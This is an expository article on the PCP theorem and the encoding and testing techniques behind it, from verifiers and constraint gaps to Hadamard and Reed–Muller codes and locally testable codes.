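# The PCP theorem and checking a proof by reading only a few bits

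## What it means to check a proof by reading a few bits

The PCP theorem is a result in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources computations need. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof", a proof in a format that lets a checker test it by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. Six computer scientists proved the theorem in two papers in 1992. It establishes that every formal proof of a precisely stated claim has a version in such a format. Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* compares this to reformatting a restaurant bill, however long, so that a diner can check the total with a few queries instead of adding up every line. Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* presents the theorem both as a result about proofs and as a result about optimisation, namely that for many problems a nearly best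 solution is as hard to compute as the best one.

### Claims, proofs and the class NP

A standard example of a claim comes from 3SAT, a problem about logical formulas. A 3SAT formula has variables that can each be true or false, written 1 or 0, and a list of clauses. Each clause mentions at most three variables and holds if at least one of them has the right value. Here is a small formula with three clauses:

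- x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true
- x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is true
- x₁ is false, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is false

The claim is that some assignment of values satisfies all the clauses, and a proof is such an assignment. Here the string 001 is a proof, but 010 is not, because it breaks the first clause. The prover writes the string, and nobody has to trust the prover or know how it found the string. The verifier is a program that takes the formula and the string, checks each clause, and accepts if all of them hold.

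That check is quick even for a huge formula. It takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the claim. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a satisfying assignment, and most researchers believe that none exists.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have proofs of this kind. *The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation* (O'Donnell, 2005), from a university course, defines a problem as being in NP if it has a polynomial-time verifier that accepts at least one polynomial-length proof for each true claim and rejects whatever the prover writes for a false claim.

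Besides puzzles, NP includes claims of the form "this statement has a proof at most n bits long", in any formal system of mathematics where a program can check every line, such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition* gives essentially this as one of two basic examples of an NP problem, with the proof as the assignment. Sudan's *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs* (1998) explains that a polynomial-time program can turn any such claim into a 3SAT formula that has a satisfying assignment exactly when the statement has a proof within the given length. A method for checking 3SAT assignments is therefore a method for checking formal proofs in general.

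### Why sampling an ordinary proof fails

Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and exactly one of them is false. A verifier that picks 30 different steps at random finds the false one with probability 30/10,000, or 0.3%. To raise that probability to 95%, it has to check 9,500 steps, which is nearly the whole proof. A single false step is a fair example. The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* mentions the familiar "proofs" that 1 = 2, which depend on one well-hidden slip.

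Writing the proof as a 3SAT assignment helps a little, because a critic can then show that the assignment is wrong by pointing to one broken clause, and so to at most three bits. Finding that clause is no easier than before, though. A verifier that checks one random clause out of n reads at most three bits, but its chance of catching a bad assignment may be as low as 1/n, because some unsatisfiable formulas have assignments that break only one clause. With 10,000 clauses, the verifier would need about 46,000 random checks to bring the chance of missing a single broken clause below 1%, more than four times as many as it would need to check every clause once.

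Sampling fails here because the errors are rare. If a tenth of the steps were false, 30 random steps would miss all the false ones only about 4% of the time, whether the proof had ten thousand steps or ten million. A PCP makes sampling work by using a format in which every attempt to prove a false claim fails a fixed fraction of the possible spot checks.

The verifier must randomly choose which positions to read. If it always read the same 30 positions for a given claim, the prover would only need to get those 30 right. Anyone could then check the claim without a prover by trying all 2³⁰ (about a billion) ways of filling those positions and seeing whether one passes. That number does not grow with the length of the claim, so any problem with such a verifier could be solved in polynomial time.

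### Queries, coins and two probabilities

*Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998) defines a verifier as a polynomial-time program that has the claim x, a string of random bits, and access to a proof π. The verifier can read any position of π by writing down its address, which counts as one query. It first reads the whole claim and the random bits and uses them to compute a list of positions. It then reads the proof bits at those positions and computes whether to accept or reject. Such a verifier is nonadaptive, meaning that what it finds at one position cannot change where it looks next, because the list depends only on the claim and the random bits.

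Two probabilities describe how reliable the verifier is, and both are over its coin tosses. Completeness is the probability that it accepts a correct proof of a true claim. Soundness error is the highest probability with which it accepts any purported proof of a false one. The class PCP[r, q] contains every problem that has a verifier with at most r(n) coin tosses and at most q(n) queries for which

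- if x is true, there is a proof π with Pr[V accepts] = 1;
- if x is false, every string π has Pr[V accepts] ≤ 1/2.

So completeness is 1, meaning the verifier always accepts a correct proof, whatever its coin tosses. The ordinary verifier for 3SAT also fits the definition, since it tosses no coins and reads the whole proof. In this notation NP is PCP[0, poly(n)], where poly(n) stands for any fixed power of n.

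The number of coins limits how much of a proof the verifier could ever reach. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes, so a verifier with ten coins and three queries can reach at most 3,072 positions, and a cheating prover could write anything in the others. With r coins and q queries, the limit is q·2ʳ positions. To have a chance of reaching most of a proof with few queries, the verifier needs roughly as many coins as the base-2 logarithm of the proof's length, or about 20 for a million positions. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, call this an absolute minimum.

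### The theorem and its constant

The PCP theorem is the equation

**NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)]**

where O(log n) means at most a constant times log n, and O(1) means at most a constant. In plain words: for every problem in NP there is a verifier that reads a fixed number of bits of the proof, however long the claim and the proof may be. If the claim is true, the prover can write a proof of polynomial length that this verifier always accepts. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects at least half the time, whatever string the prover puts in front of it. One number of queries even serves for all of NP, Arora and Barak note, because every problem in the class translates into 3SAT.

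Radhakrishnan and Sudan cite an estimate that the 1992 verifier read about a million bits, with a soundness error of about one half. Johan Håstad later reduced this to three bits with an error just above one half, but his verifier has completeness slightly below 1, so it occasionally rejects a correct proof. Harsha and Sridharan (2007), in *PCPs*, report that a nonadaptive three-query verifier with completeness exactly 1 cannot have an error below 5/8 unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution. If the verifier can instead choose its next position after seeing the previous bit, it can have completeness 1 and an error as close to one half as desired.

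The verifier can lower its error of one half by running several times on the same proof, with fresh coins each time, and rejecting if any run rejects. The runs are independent, so their error probabilities multiply. After seven runs, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/128, or about 0.8%. After 100 runs, the probability is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Seven runs use seven times as many coins and queries as one run, so the number of queries is still constant.

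For the same reason, the figure of one half in the definition is arbitrary. A verifier with a soundness error of 0.99 would need 459 runs to get below 1%, however long the proof is. The random check of one 3SAT clause can have an error as high as 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as the formula grows, so the number of runs has to grow too. Repetition also lowers completeness when it is below 1, since k runs turn completeness c into cᵏ. A verifier that accepts correct proofs 99% of the time accepts them only 93% of the time after seven runs.

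### What the guarantee requires and what it covers

Before a proof can be checked this way, the prover must convert it from its ordinary form into the special format, which uses an error-correcting code to make any error show up in many places. O'Donnell notes that a program can do this conversion in polynomial time.

Drastic changes in the format of a proof are not unusual in this field. Radhakrishnan and Sudan give an example that they credit to Joe Kilian. Given a mathematical statement and a page limit for its proof, say 10,000 pages, a program can efficiently compute three enormous whole numbers N, L and U such that the statement has a proof within the limit exactly when N has a divisor between L and U. The divisor then serves as the proof, although it does not look like a conventional one.

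The verifier can skip most of the proof but must read the whole claim, because changing a single clause can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The theorem is therefore mainly about reducing the number of times the verifier looks at the proof, not about speed. O'Donnell objects to enthusiastic descriptions that say it greatly reduces the verifier's working time. The computation before those looks may take longer than checking an ordinary proof from end to end.

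The error bound applies to every false claim and every string that a prover might offer for it, with no assumption about what typical mistakes look like. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may know the verifier's program, but it must commit to a string before the verifier tosses its coins. If it knew the tosses in advance, it could fill in the few positions the verifier would read and leave the rest blank.

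The guarantee is about false claims, so acceptance is evidence that the claim is true, but not that the proof is free of mistakes. Suppose someone takes a correct proof of a true claim, already in the special format, and flips 1% of its bits at random. A verifier that reads three bits will hit a flipped one only about 3% of the time, so it will usually accept. This does no harm, because the claim is still true. Sudan starts from this kind of redundancy when working out what the format has to look like.

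### The easy half of the proof

The equation means that every problem with such a verifier is in NP and that every problem in NP has such a verifier. The first part takes only a paragraph to prove. Arora and Safra do it by going through every possible run of the verifier.

Let V be a verifier that tosses c·log₂ n coins and makes q queries, with c and q constant. The coins can fall in 2^(c·log₂ n) = nᶜ ways. For each outcome, V reads at most q positions, so at most q·nᶜ positions of the proof can be read, and the prover can leave out the rest. The remaining proof has polynomial length. An ordinary verifier without coins can read all of it, run V once for each of the nᶜ coin sequences, and accept only if V accepts every time. This takes nᶜ times the running time of V, which is again polynomial. With n = 1,000, c = 2 and q = 3, for instance, the ordinary verifier runs V a million times and reads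 a proof of at most three million bits.

If the claim is true, V accepts the correct proof on every coin sequence, so the new verifier accepts. If the claim is false, V rejects any string on at least half of the sequences. The new verifier tries every sequence and rejects if V rejects on any of them, so it rejects too. It never errs, so the problem is in NP.

The converse, that every problem in NP has such a verifier, is the hard direction to prove. Arora and Barak attribute most of the difficulty to the soundness condition, which requires every string offered as a proof of a false claim to fail at least half of those nᶜ runs, even though an ordinary proof of the same claim may contain only one mistake.

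## Writing the claim as small constraints with a gap

The programs that check proofs differ greatly from one NP problem to another, so a general construction needs a common form for all of them. The Cook–Levin theorem, which Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin discovered independently around 1971, provides one. It replaces any polynomial-time check with a long list of conditions, each on only a few bits. This is why every problem in NP translates into 3SAT.

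### A computation as a table

The construction treats the checking program as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program with at most a polynomial slowdown. The machine has a tape with one symbol in each cell, a head over one cell, and a fixed number of internal states. At each step, its state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next.

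Now write down the whole tape after every step, one row below the other. In the layout of MIT's *NP-Complete Problems and the Cook-Levin Theorem*, a marker for the current state stands just to the left of the cell under the head, so each row records everything about the machine at that moment. A program that runs for 1,000 steps needs about 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The table is a record of an accepting run if it meets four kinds of condition:

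- every cell contains exactly one symbol;
- the first row is a correct starting position;
- every row follows from the row above it by the machine's rules;
- the last row contains the accepting state.

*Probablistically Checkable Proofs* (Beame and Re, 2004) describes how the claim fixes the opening cells of the first row and leaves the cells after them open for any proof the prover chooses. So there is a correct way to complete the table if and only if some proof makes the program accept.

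To check the third condition, it is enough to look at every window of two rows by three columns, because a single step changes at most three cells, all of them next to the head. For example, a window with *a b a* on top and *a a a* below is illegal, because the middle symbol changed while the head was somewhere else. If the first row is right and all the windows are legal, every row follows from the one above, by induction down the table. A table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has 999 × 998 = 997,002 windows. With ten possible symbols, the six cells of a window can have a million different contents, some legal and some not. This number depends only on the program, so it stays the same when the claim gets longer.

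A full table is wasteful, since most cells just copy the cell above. Arora and Barak keep only a snapshot of each step, with the machine's state and the symbols under its heads. Each snapshot depends on the previous one, on the one from the last time the head was in the same place, and on one input bit. For a program with T steps, this gives a formula of size about T log T, compared with T² for the table. *The Cook-Levin Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025) gives a version of size T³, because it has a separate constraint for every step and every pair of positions to rule out the head being in both. For a million steps, leaving out constant factors, the three sizes are 2 × 10⁷, 10¹² and 10¹⁸. All three are polynomial, and the prover's extra work is mechanical in each case, since it just runs the program on its ordinary proof and records what happens.

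### The value of a list of constraints

The result is a constraint satisfaction problem. It has variables that can be 0 or 1 (a few of them encode each cell of the table) and m constraints, each of which depends on at most q of the variables. 3SAT is the special case where q is 3 and every constraint is a clause. The value of such a problem φ is the largest fraction of constraints that any single assignment satisfies:

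**val(φ) = max over assignments u of (number of constraints that u satisfies) / m**

A true claim gives value 1. A false claim gives something less, but often only very slightly less.

Take a program that checks whether a string has an even number of 1s. It reads from left to right with one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. The string 10110 has three 1s, so the claim that the number is even is false. Let s₀ be the memory bit at the start and s₁ to s₅ its values after each symbol. The constraints are

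- s₀ = 0
- s₁ ≠ s₀
- s₂ = s₁
- s₃ ≠ s₂
- s₄ ≠ s₃
- s₅ = s₄
- s₅ = 0

The first six constraints force s₅ to be 1, which contradicts the seventh. But the assignment 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 satisfies all except the last, and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 satisfies all except the fifth. The value is 6/7, and the prover can put the one broken constraint anywhere in the list. For a string of a million symbols with an odd number of 1s, there are 1,000,002 constraints, and the prover still needs to break only one. A verifier that picks a constraint at random will find it about once in a million tries.

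The same thing happens with every Cook–Levin table. A prover can cheat by running the checking program on any string, recording the run accurately, and stopping when the program rejects. Every window is then legal, and only the condition on the last row fails. Arora (1998), in *The Approximability of NP-hard Problems*, attributes this to the fragility of computation histories, where changing one bit can destroy correctness. A few years before the PCP theorem, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis had called computation "an inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object", in a passage that Arora and Barak quote. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis doubted that a general translation could do better.

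Some false claims already give formulas with a large gap. Take three variables and all eight clauses that contain each of them once, either plain or negated. Every assignment breaks exactly one of the eight, so the value is 7/8. A thousand copies of this, each with its own variables, make a formula with 8,000 clauses in which every assignment breaks 1,000. Checking one random clause exposes the false claim with probability 1/8, however many copies there are. No formula whose clauses all have three different variables can have a lower value, because a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (Harsha and Charikar, 2010) gives the full argument.

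A PCP needs a translation that sends every true claim to value 1 and every false claim to value at most 1 − ε, where the gap ε is a positive constant that does not shrink as the claims grow.

### Why a verifier is a list of constraints

The PCP theorem is equivalent to the statement that every problem in NP has such a translation, for some constants q and ε. Both directions of the proof are short.

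Suppose a verifier tosses c·log₂ n coins, makes q queries and has soundness error 1/2. The claim x and a particular sequence of coin tosses r determine which q positions of the proof the verifier reads and which of the 2^q possible patterns it accepts there. If each position of the proof is treated as a variable, this is a constraint on q variables. The nᶜ coin sequences, which the easy half of the theorem went through one by one, therefore give a list of nᶜ constraints. A program can write out the list in polynomial time by running the verifier on every sequence with every possible pattern of answers.

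A proof π is now an assignment to the variables, and

**Pr[V accepts π] = fraction of the constraints that π satisfies**

because each coin sequence is equally likely and contributes one constraint. The value of the list is therefore the verifier's highest acceptance probability over all proofs. It is 1 if the claim is true and at most 1/2 if it is false, which is a gap of at least 1/2. An adaptive verifier fits too. Its constraint for a given coin sequence depends on all the positions it might reach, and there are fewer than 2^q of those.

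Every coin doubles the length of the list, so the bound on coins is essential. With (log₂ n)² coins and n = 1,000, the list would have about 10³⁰ entries. Each coin saved halves the list, and according to *Derandomized Parallel Repetition via Structured PCPs* (2010), verifiers that need only slightly more than log₂ n coins give constraint systems of almost linear size.

For the other direction, suppose that a translation with gap ε exists. The new verifier applies it to the claim, without reading the proof, and obtains m constraints. The proof is an assignment to their variables. The verifier picks one constraint at random, using about log₂ m coin tosses, reads its q variables and accepts if the constraint holds. If the claim is true, the verifier always accepts a correct assignment. If the claim is false, it accepts with probability at most 1 − ε, and about 0.69/ε repetitions reduce that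 to one half.

*The Quantum PCP Conjecture* (2013) describes a form of the PCP theorem, due to Irit Dinur, in which each constraint involves just two variables and at most 99% of the constraints can hold together if the claim is false. The variables take values from a fixed alphabet of more than two symbols, because a fast algorithm can decide whether a set of constraints on two bits each can all hold together. With a gap of 1%, 69 repetitions are enough to reject a false claim with probability at least 1/2, so the verifier reads 138 symbols.

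### Rewriting the tests as 3SAT clauses

A verifier's tests can be any yes-or-no functions of q bits, while the best-known form of the theorem is about 3SAT. Converting the tests to 3SAT clauses makes the gap smaller, but it remains a constant that doesn't depend on the input size.

The first example is a test that accepts if three bits have an even sum. It rejects the four patterns 100, 010, 001 and 111. A separate clause can rule out each one. For example, "b₁ is false, or b₂ is true, or b₃ is true" fails only for 100. The test therefore becomes four clauses, exactly one of which fails when the test fails. If an assignment violates half of the tests, it violates an eighth of the clauses.

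A test on more than three bits gives clauses that are too long, and these have to be split. Take "a or b or c or d". With a new variable z, it becomes the pair

- a is true, or b is true, or z is true
- z is false, or c is true, or d is true

If any of the original four is true, some choice of z satisfies both clauses. If all four are false, z would have to be both true and false, so one of the two clauses fails whatever the prover writes for z. Repeating this split turns a clause on t variables into t − 2 clauses with t − 3 new variables. The prover must also supply values for the new variables, which makes the proof longer.

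For a verifier with 10 queries and error 1/2, the numbers are as follows. Each test rejects at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and each pattern costs one clause on 10 variables, which splits into 8 short ones. That makes at most 8,192 clauses per test. For a false claim at least half of the tests fail, and each failed test is certain to break only one clause. The guaranteed fraction of broken clauses is then

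1/2 × 1/8,192 = 1/16,384

Arora and Barak use the rounder bound ε/(q·2^q), which is 1/20,480 here. The gap has shrunk from one half to less than a hundredth of a percent. A verifier that reads one clause of this formula at a time would need 11,357 repetitions to bring the error back to one half, so it would read 34,071 bits where the original verifier read 10. The equivalence still holds because both numbers are constants, but it does not guarantee that the constants are small.

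The factor 2^q is far too large for the 1992 verifier, which makes an estimated million queries. Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *The PCP Theorem*, get a smaller factor by first writing each test as a circuit of simple logic gates, with a new variable for each gate and a few clauses to tie it to its inputs. Any test on q bits has a circuit with at most about 2^q/q gates, and many tests need far fewer. To test whether a million bits have an even sum, a circuit can add them one at a time, using 999,999 gates with four clauses each. Listing the rejected patterns would take 2^999,999 clauses before any splitting.

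### The theorem as a fact about optimisation

In this form, the PCP theorem is the statement that, for some constant ρ below 1, every problem in NP translates into 3SAT formulas with value 1 for true claims and value below ρ for false ones. This version is about MAX-3SAT, the optimisation problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, and involves no verifier, coins or queries.

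Suppose ρ were 0.99 and we had a polynomial-time algorithm that always satisfied at least 99% as many clauses as the best assignment does. We could translate a claim into a formula with 10,000 clauses, run the algorithm and count the clauses it satisfies. If the claim is true, the algorithm satisfies at least 9,900. If it is false, no assignment satisfies that many. We could tell from the count whether the claim is true, so we could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. This wouldn't work with a plain Cook–Levin formula, because an assignment might satisfy 9,999 clauses even when the claim is false.

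Arora and Barak match the two vocabularies term by term:

| In terms of proofs | In terms of optimisation |
|---|---|
| verifier | list of constraints |
| proof | assignment to the variables |
| length of the proof | number of variables |
| number of queries | variables per constraint |
| number of coin tosses | base-2 logarithm of the number of constraints |
| soundness error | highest value for a false claim |

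The route from optimisation back to proofs must start from a translation with a gap. The absence of a fast approximation algorithm would not, on its own, give a verifier anything to sample.

Uriel Feige, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues used this connection in 1991 to show that the largest clique in a network (a set of points all linked to each other) is hard to approximate. Arora recalls that people regarded the connection as a coincidence for a while. That began to change when Arora, Lund and colleagues proved the theorem together with its consequence for MAX-3SAT in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*.

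The equivalence lets a proof of the theorem work with either the verifier or the constraints, but the proof must still establish the gap. The 1992 proof designs a verifier and gets the constraints from it, whereas Dinur's later proof enlarges the gap in the constraints directly.

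## Encoding the proof so that one error appears in many places

The 1992 proof creates the gap by having the prover encode the assignment with an error-correcting code. If two assignments differ in even one variable, their encodings differ in a large share of positions.

### Distance, rate and the trouble with copying

A code maps every message of k bits to a codeword of n bits, where n is at least k. Its rate is k/n, so a code of rate 1/3 makes messages three times as long. The distance between two strings of equal length is the fraction of positions where they differ, and the distance of a code is the smallest distance between two different codewords. If a code has distance 1/2, a codeword with less than a quarter of its positions damaged still has a unique nearest codeword, because two codewords that close to the same string would differ in less than half of their positions.

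Repeating the proof many times is also a code, but it doesn't make an error easier to find. If a proof has 10,000 steps, one of them false, then 1,000 copies contain ten million steps, 1,000 of them false, and checking 30 random steps still finds a false one only 0.3% of the time. Comparing the copies doesn't reveal the error, because they all contain it. Two 10,000-bit messages that differ in one bit have codewords at relative distance 1/10,000, however many copies there are, while making 1,000 copies reduces the rate to 1/1,000.

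A large distance between codewords is not enough either, because a cheating prover can write a string that isn't a codeword. It could splice together the encodings of several assignments, each of which satisfies different constraints. The verifier therefore needs a test that reads a few positions and tends to reject any string far from every codeword. Such a test will usually miss one flipped bit in a long codeword, but this is harmless because the string still determines a single message.

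It is easy to construct a code that has only one of the two properties, local testability and large distance. Goldreich and Sudan, in *Locally Testable Codes and PCPs of Almost-Linear Length*, mention the code that contains every string of a given length. It needs no testing because every string is a codeword, but two codewords may differ in just one position. A code chosen at random very probably has a good rate and a good distance, but Dinur, Evra and colleagues (2021), in *Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality*, point out that testing it takes a number of queries proportional to its length.

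### The Hadamard code and the linearity test

The simplest code with both properties is the Hadamard code. For a message a of k bits, the codeword has one entry for every string x of k bits, namely

**a·x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₖxₖ (mod 2)**

The Hadamard code has one entry for each bit string x, equal to the parity of the message bits that x selects. For the message 101, the entries for x = 000, 001, 010 through 111 are 01011010. For the message 100, they are 00001111. The messages differ in one bit out of three, and the codewords differ in four out of eight.

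Any two distinct Hadamard codewords differ in exactly half of their positions. Suppose they encode strings a and b that differ in bit i, and pair each position x with the one obtained by flipping bit i of x. The flip changes exactly one of a·x and b·x, so the two codewords agree at one position in each pair and differ at the other.

The codewords are exactly the tables of linear functions, meaning functions f with f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, where strings are added bit by bit modulo 2. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned this equation into a test:

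- pick x and y at random;
- read f(x), f(y) and f(x + y);
- accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

A linear function always passes the test. The test rejects any other table with probability at least the table's distance to the nearest linear function. For example, flipping the last bit of the linear table 01011010 gives a table at distance 1/8, which the test rejects for 18 of the 64 possible pairs, or 28%. Each of the three queries goes to a uniformly random position, so a table with a fraction ε of wrong entries fails at most 3ε of the time.

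The shortest proof of the theorem uses Fourier analysis, and *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) credits it to Mihir Bellare and colleagues. Replace the values 0 and 1 by +1 and −1, and write F for the resulting function. The test accepts exactly when F(x)F(y)F(x + y) = 1, so, as *Stabilizer Testing and Magic Entropy via Quantum Fourier Analysis* (2023) puts it in a formula,

**Pr[accept] = ½ (1 + E[F(x)F(y)F(x + y)])**

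where E is the average over all x and y. For each linear function a, let c(a) be the fraction of positions where f agrees with a, minus the fraction where it disagrees. If δ is the distance to the nearest linear function, the largest c(a) is 1 − 2δ. Since different linear functions agree exactly half of the time, the squares of all the c(a) add up to 1, and the average in the formula equals the sum of their cubes. Therefore

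**E[F(x)F(y)F(x + y)] = Σ c(a)³ ≤ max c(a) · Σ c(a)² = 1 − 2δ**

and the probability of acceptance is at most ½(1 + 1 − 2δ) = 1 − δ.

The same inequality also applies to tables that often fail the test. A random table passes about half of the time, and a table that passes with probability 1/2 + η must agree with some linear function on at least a fraction 1/2 + η of the positions.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld gave a different proof, which *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) carries out in a formal system. Their proof builds a corrected table whose entry at x is the most common value of f(y) + f(x + y) over all y, and shows that if the test rarely fails, this table is linear and close to f.

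### Reading a damaged table as if it were correct

The verifier can correct a single entry in a similar way. To find the value at x of the linear function nearest to f, it picks a random y, reads f(y) and f(x + y), and adds them. If a fraction ε of the table is wrong, each of the two positions is wrong with probability ε, so the sum is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. With 5% of the table wrong, one attempt succeeds at least 90% of the time, and a majority vote over three attempts succeeds at least 97% of the time.

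This works for every x, even one where the prover deliberately wrote a false entry, because the verifier finds the value at x by reading two positions that are each uniformly random. Once a table has passed the linearity test enough times, the verifier can therefore choose any position and almost always recover the value of one fixed codeword there.

The drawback of the Hadamard code is its length. A 20-bit message becomes a codeword of about a million bits, and a 300-bit message becomes one of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits. The code is useful only for short messages, such as the solution of a small system of equations.

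### Low-degree polynomials

Polynomials give much shorter codewords. The arithmetic is done in a finite field, such as the numbers from 0 to p − 1 with sums and products reduced modulo a prime p. The message determines a polynomial, and the codeword lists that polynomial's values at all points. If the polynomial has several variables, the code is called a Reed–Muller code.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d in one variable agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d zeros. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. If d is smaller than the number of field elements |F|, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points. The proof uses a direction in which the highest-degree part of their difference is not zero. Parallel lines in this direction cover the whole space. On each line, the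 difference is a non-zero polynomial in one variable, so it has at most d zeros among the line's |F| points.

A million bits, for example, fit on a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points. Over the field with 2,971 elements, exactly one polynomial in three variables, with degree at most 99 in each, takes those values on the grid. The codeword lists this polynomial's values at all 2,971³ points, or about 26 billion entries. Because the total degree is at most 297, two different polynomials of this kind differ on at least 90% of those points. A Hadamard codeword for the same message would have 2^1,000,000 entries.

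A test for low degree can use the fact that a polynomial of degree d, restricted to a line x + ty, is a polynomial of degree at most d in the single variable t. In the line test of Arora, Lund and colleagues, the prover supplies a second table that lists the d + 1 coefficients of this one-variable polynomial for every line. The verifier picks a random line, reads its coefficients, and checks the polynomial they define against the main table at one random point on the line. Beame and Sabharwal state that polynomials of total degree at most d always pass, and that if a table fails with probability δ, for δ below some fixed constant, it is within distance 2δ of such a polynomial.

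Local correction works along lines too. To find the value at x, the verifier picks a random direction y, reads the table at x + y, x + 2y, …, x + (d + 1)y, and computes the one polynomial of degree at most d that passes through these values. Its value at t = 0 is the answer. For degree 2, the calculation is

**p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3)**

so the values 2, 5 and 10 give 6 − 15 + 10 = 1, which is correct for p(t) = t² + 1. If a fraction δ of the table is wrong, the answer is right with probability at least 1 − (d + 1)δ.

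These methods read more bits than the linearity test. In the example with degree 297, one run of the line test reads 298 coefficients and one value, each 12 bits long, for a total of 3,588 bits. This number grows with the degree, so polynomial codes alone do not reduce the number of bits the verifier reads to a constant.

A variant of the line test uses subspaces of more than one dimension, and recent work studies sparse versions that use only a small selection of points and subspaces. An earlier analysis of a sparse test applied only to tables that passed at least four fifths of the time. Dikstein, Oppenheim and Valentiner-Branth (2026), in *Polynomial Swap Coboundary Expansion with Applications to LTCs and PCPs*, supply a key ingredient for a test that works at any acceptance probability ε, however small. If a table passes this test with probability ε, it must agree with some codeword on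 at least a fraction of the positions that is polynomial in ε. The number of queries does not depend on the table's length but grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

### Locally testable codes

A code C is locally testable with q queries if it has a randomised test that reads at most q positions of a string w and meets two conditions for some constant κ > 0:

- if w is a codeword, the test always accepts;
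- if not, it rejects with probability at least κ · dist(w, C).

Here dist(w, C) is the distance from w to the nearest codeword, and neither q nor κ may depend on the length of the code. The Hadamard code satisfies this definition with q = 3 and κ = 1. Goldreich and Sudan also define a weaker version, which places no requirement on strings very close to the code.

Such codes could be useful outside proof checking. Daniel Spielman suggested in his doctoral thesis that a receiver could spot-check a block of data and ask for it again before spending time decoding it. He added that all the testable codes then available had rates approaching zero, so the encoding overhead grew without limit as messages got longer.

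### What links testable codes to PCPs

A PCP of proximity is a stronger kind of PCP. An ordinary PCP verifier reads the whole claim, but here the verifier can only query the string w that the claim is about, and these reads count towards its total number of queries. If w has the property in question, some proof makes the verifier always accept. If w is more than a distance δ from every string with the property, the verifier rejects with probability at least one half, whatever the proof. The verifier need not reject a string that lacks the property but is within δ of one that has it, because a few queries cannot reliably detect a single wrong bit.

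Goldreich (2013), in *Short Locally Testable Codes and Proofs*, explains how a PCP of proximity with a constant number of queries turns any code of constant distance into a locally testable one. The new codeword consists of many copies of the old one, followed by a proof that the old one belongs to the old code. The test runs the proximity verifier on a random copy and also compares random copies with each other. If the old codeword has a million bits and the proof has 50 million, Goldreich's formula gives about 1,000 copies, and the proof makes up less than 5% of the whole. The prover might attach an unusual proof that also passes, but the copies make up so much of the string that it is still close to a codeword of the new code.

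A PCP does not always contain a locally testable code. Goldreich and Sudan say the belief that it does is common among PCP enthusiasts but "not quite true". The standard constructions translate different ordinary proofs of a true claim into strings that are far apart, so these strings form a code. But the verifier has to reject only when the claim is false. When the claim is true, it may accept strings that are far from every translated proof. For instance, part of the string may be supposed to hold a polynomial in m variables with degree at most d in each, but the usual verifier also accepts any polynomial with total degree at most md.

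Goldreich and Sudan modified many PCPs so that they yield testable codes, though the changes were neither trivial nor natural for proof checking. Proving that every PCP for NP must contain such a code would be much harder, because it would also prove that P and NP are different. If they were equal, a verifier could decide every claim by itself and ignore the proof, and nothing in that system would be a code. Still, Gur, Minzer and colleagues (2025) write in *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs* that arguably all PCP constructions use error-correcting codes as building blocks.

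Gur and colleagues construct PCPs of proximity that need three queries, have a small soundness error, and are longer than the computation they check by only a polylogarithmic factor. They use these proofs to build codes with relaxed local decoding. A decoder for such a code reads three symbols of a slightly damaged codeword to recover one message bit, and it may output "don't know" if it detects damage. These codes have length about k² for messages of k bits, while any code whose three-query decoder must always output a bit has length at least about k³, ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases.

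### Testable codes of constant rate

For decades nobody knew whether a locally testable code with a constant number of queries could have both constant rate and constant distance. The best known codes of this kind had a rate that shrank like one over a power of log n, and some experts thought this was unavoidable. In 2021, Dinur, Evra, Livne, Lubotzky and Mozes, and independently Pavel Panteleev and Gleb Kalachev, constructed codes with both. Dinur and colleagues proved that there is an infinite family of such codes for every rate below 1.

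Their starting point was the expander code, which Michael Sipser and Daniel Spielman introduced in 1996. It puts one bit on each edge of a sparse but well-connected graph and requires the bits around every vertex to form a codeword of a small fixed code. This gives constant rate and distance, and every constraint involves only a few bits. But checking the constraints at a random vertex is not a good test, because a constraint can be independent of all the others. A string can then violate only that constraint and still be far from every codeword.

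The new codes put the bits on squares instead. The construction uses a finite group G, in which the order of multiplication may matter, and two small subsets A and B of G. The vertices of the graph are the elements of G. Each vertex g has edges to ag for every a in A and to gb for every b in B. Multiplying by a on the left and by b on the right leads to the same vertex agb in either order, so g, ag, agb and gb are the corners of a square. The squares around one vertex form a grid with a row for each a and a column for each b. A string is a codeword if, at every vertex, each row belongs to one small code and each column to another. The test picks a random vertex and checks its grid, which takes |A| · |B| queries no matter how large G is.

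Grids help because their constraints depend on one another. Suppose every row and every column must contain an even number of 1s. If all the rows obey this rule, the total number of 1s is even, so no column can be the only one that breaks it. With suitable small codes, this kind of dependence makes each grid locally testable. Every square also belongs to the grids of four vertices, and Dinur and colleagues use the fact that the graph is well connected to extend testability from the grids to the whole code.

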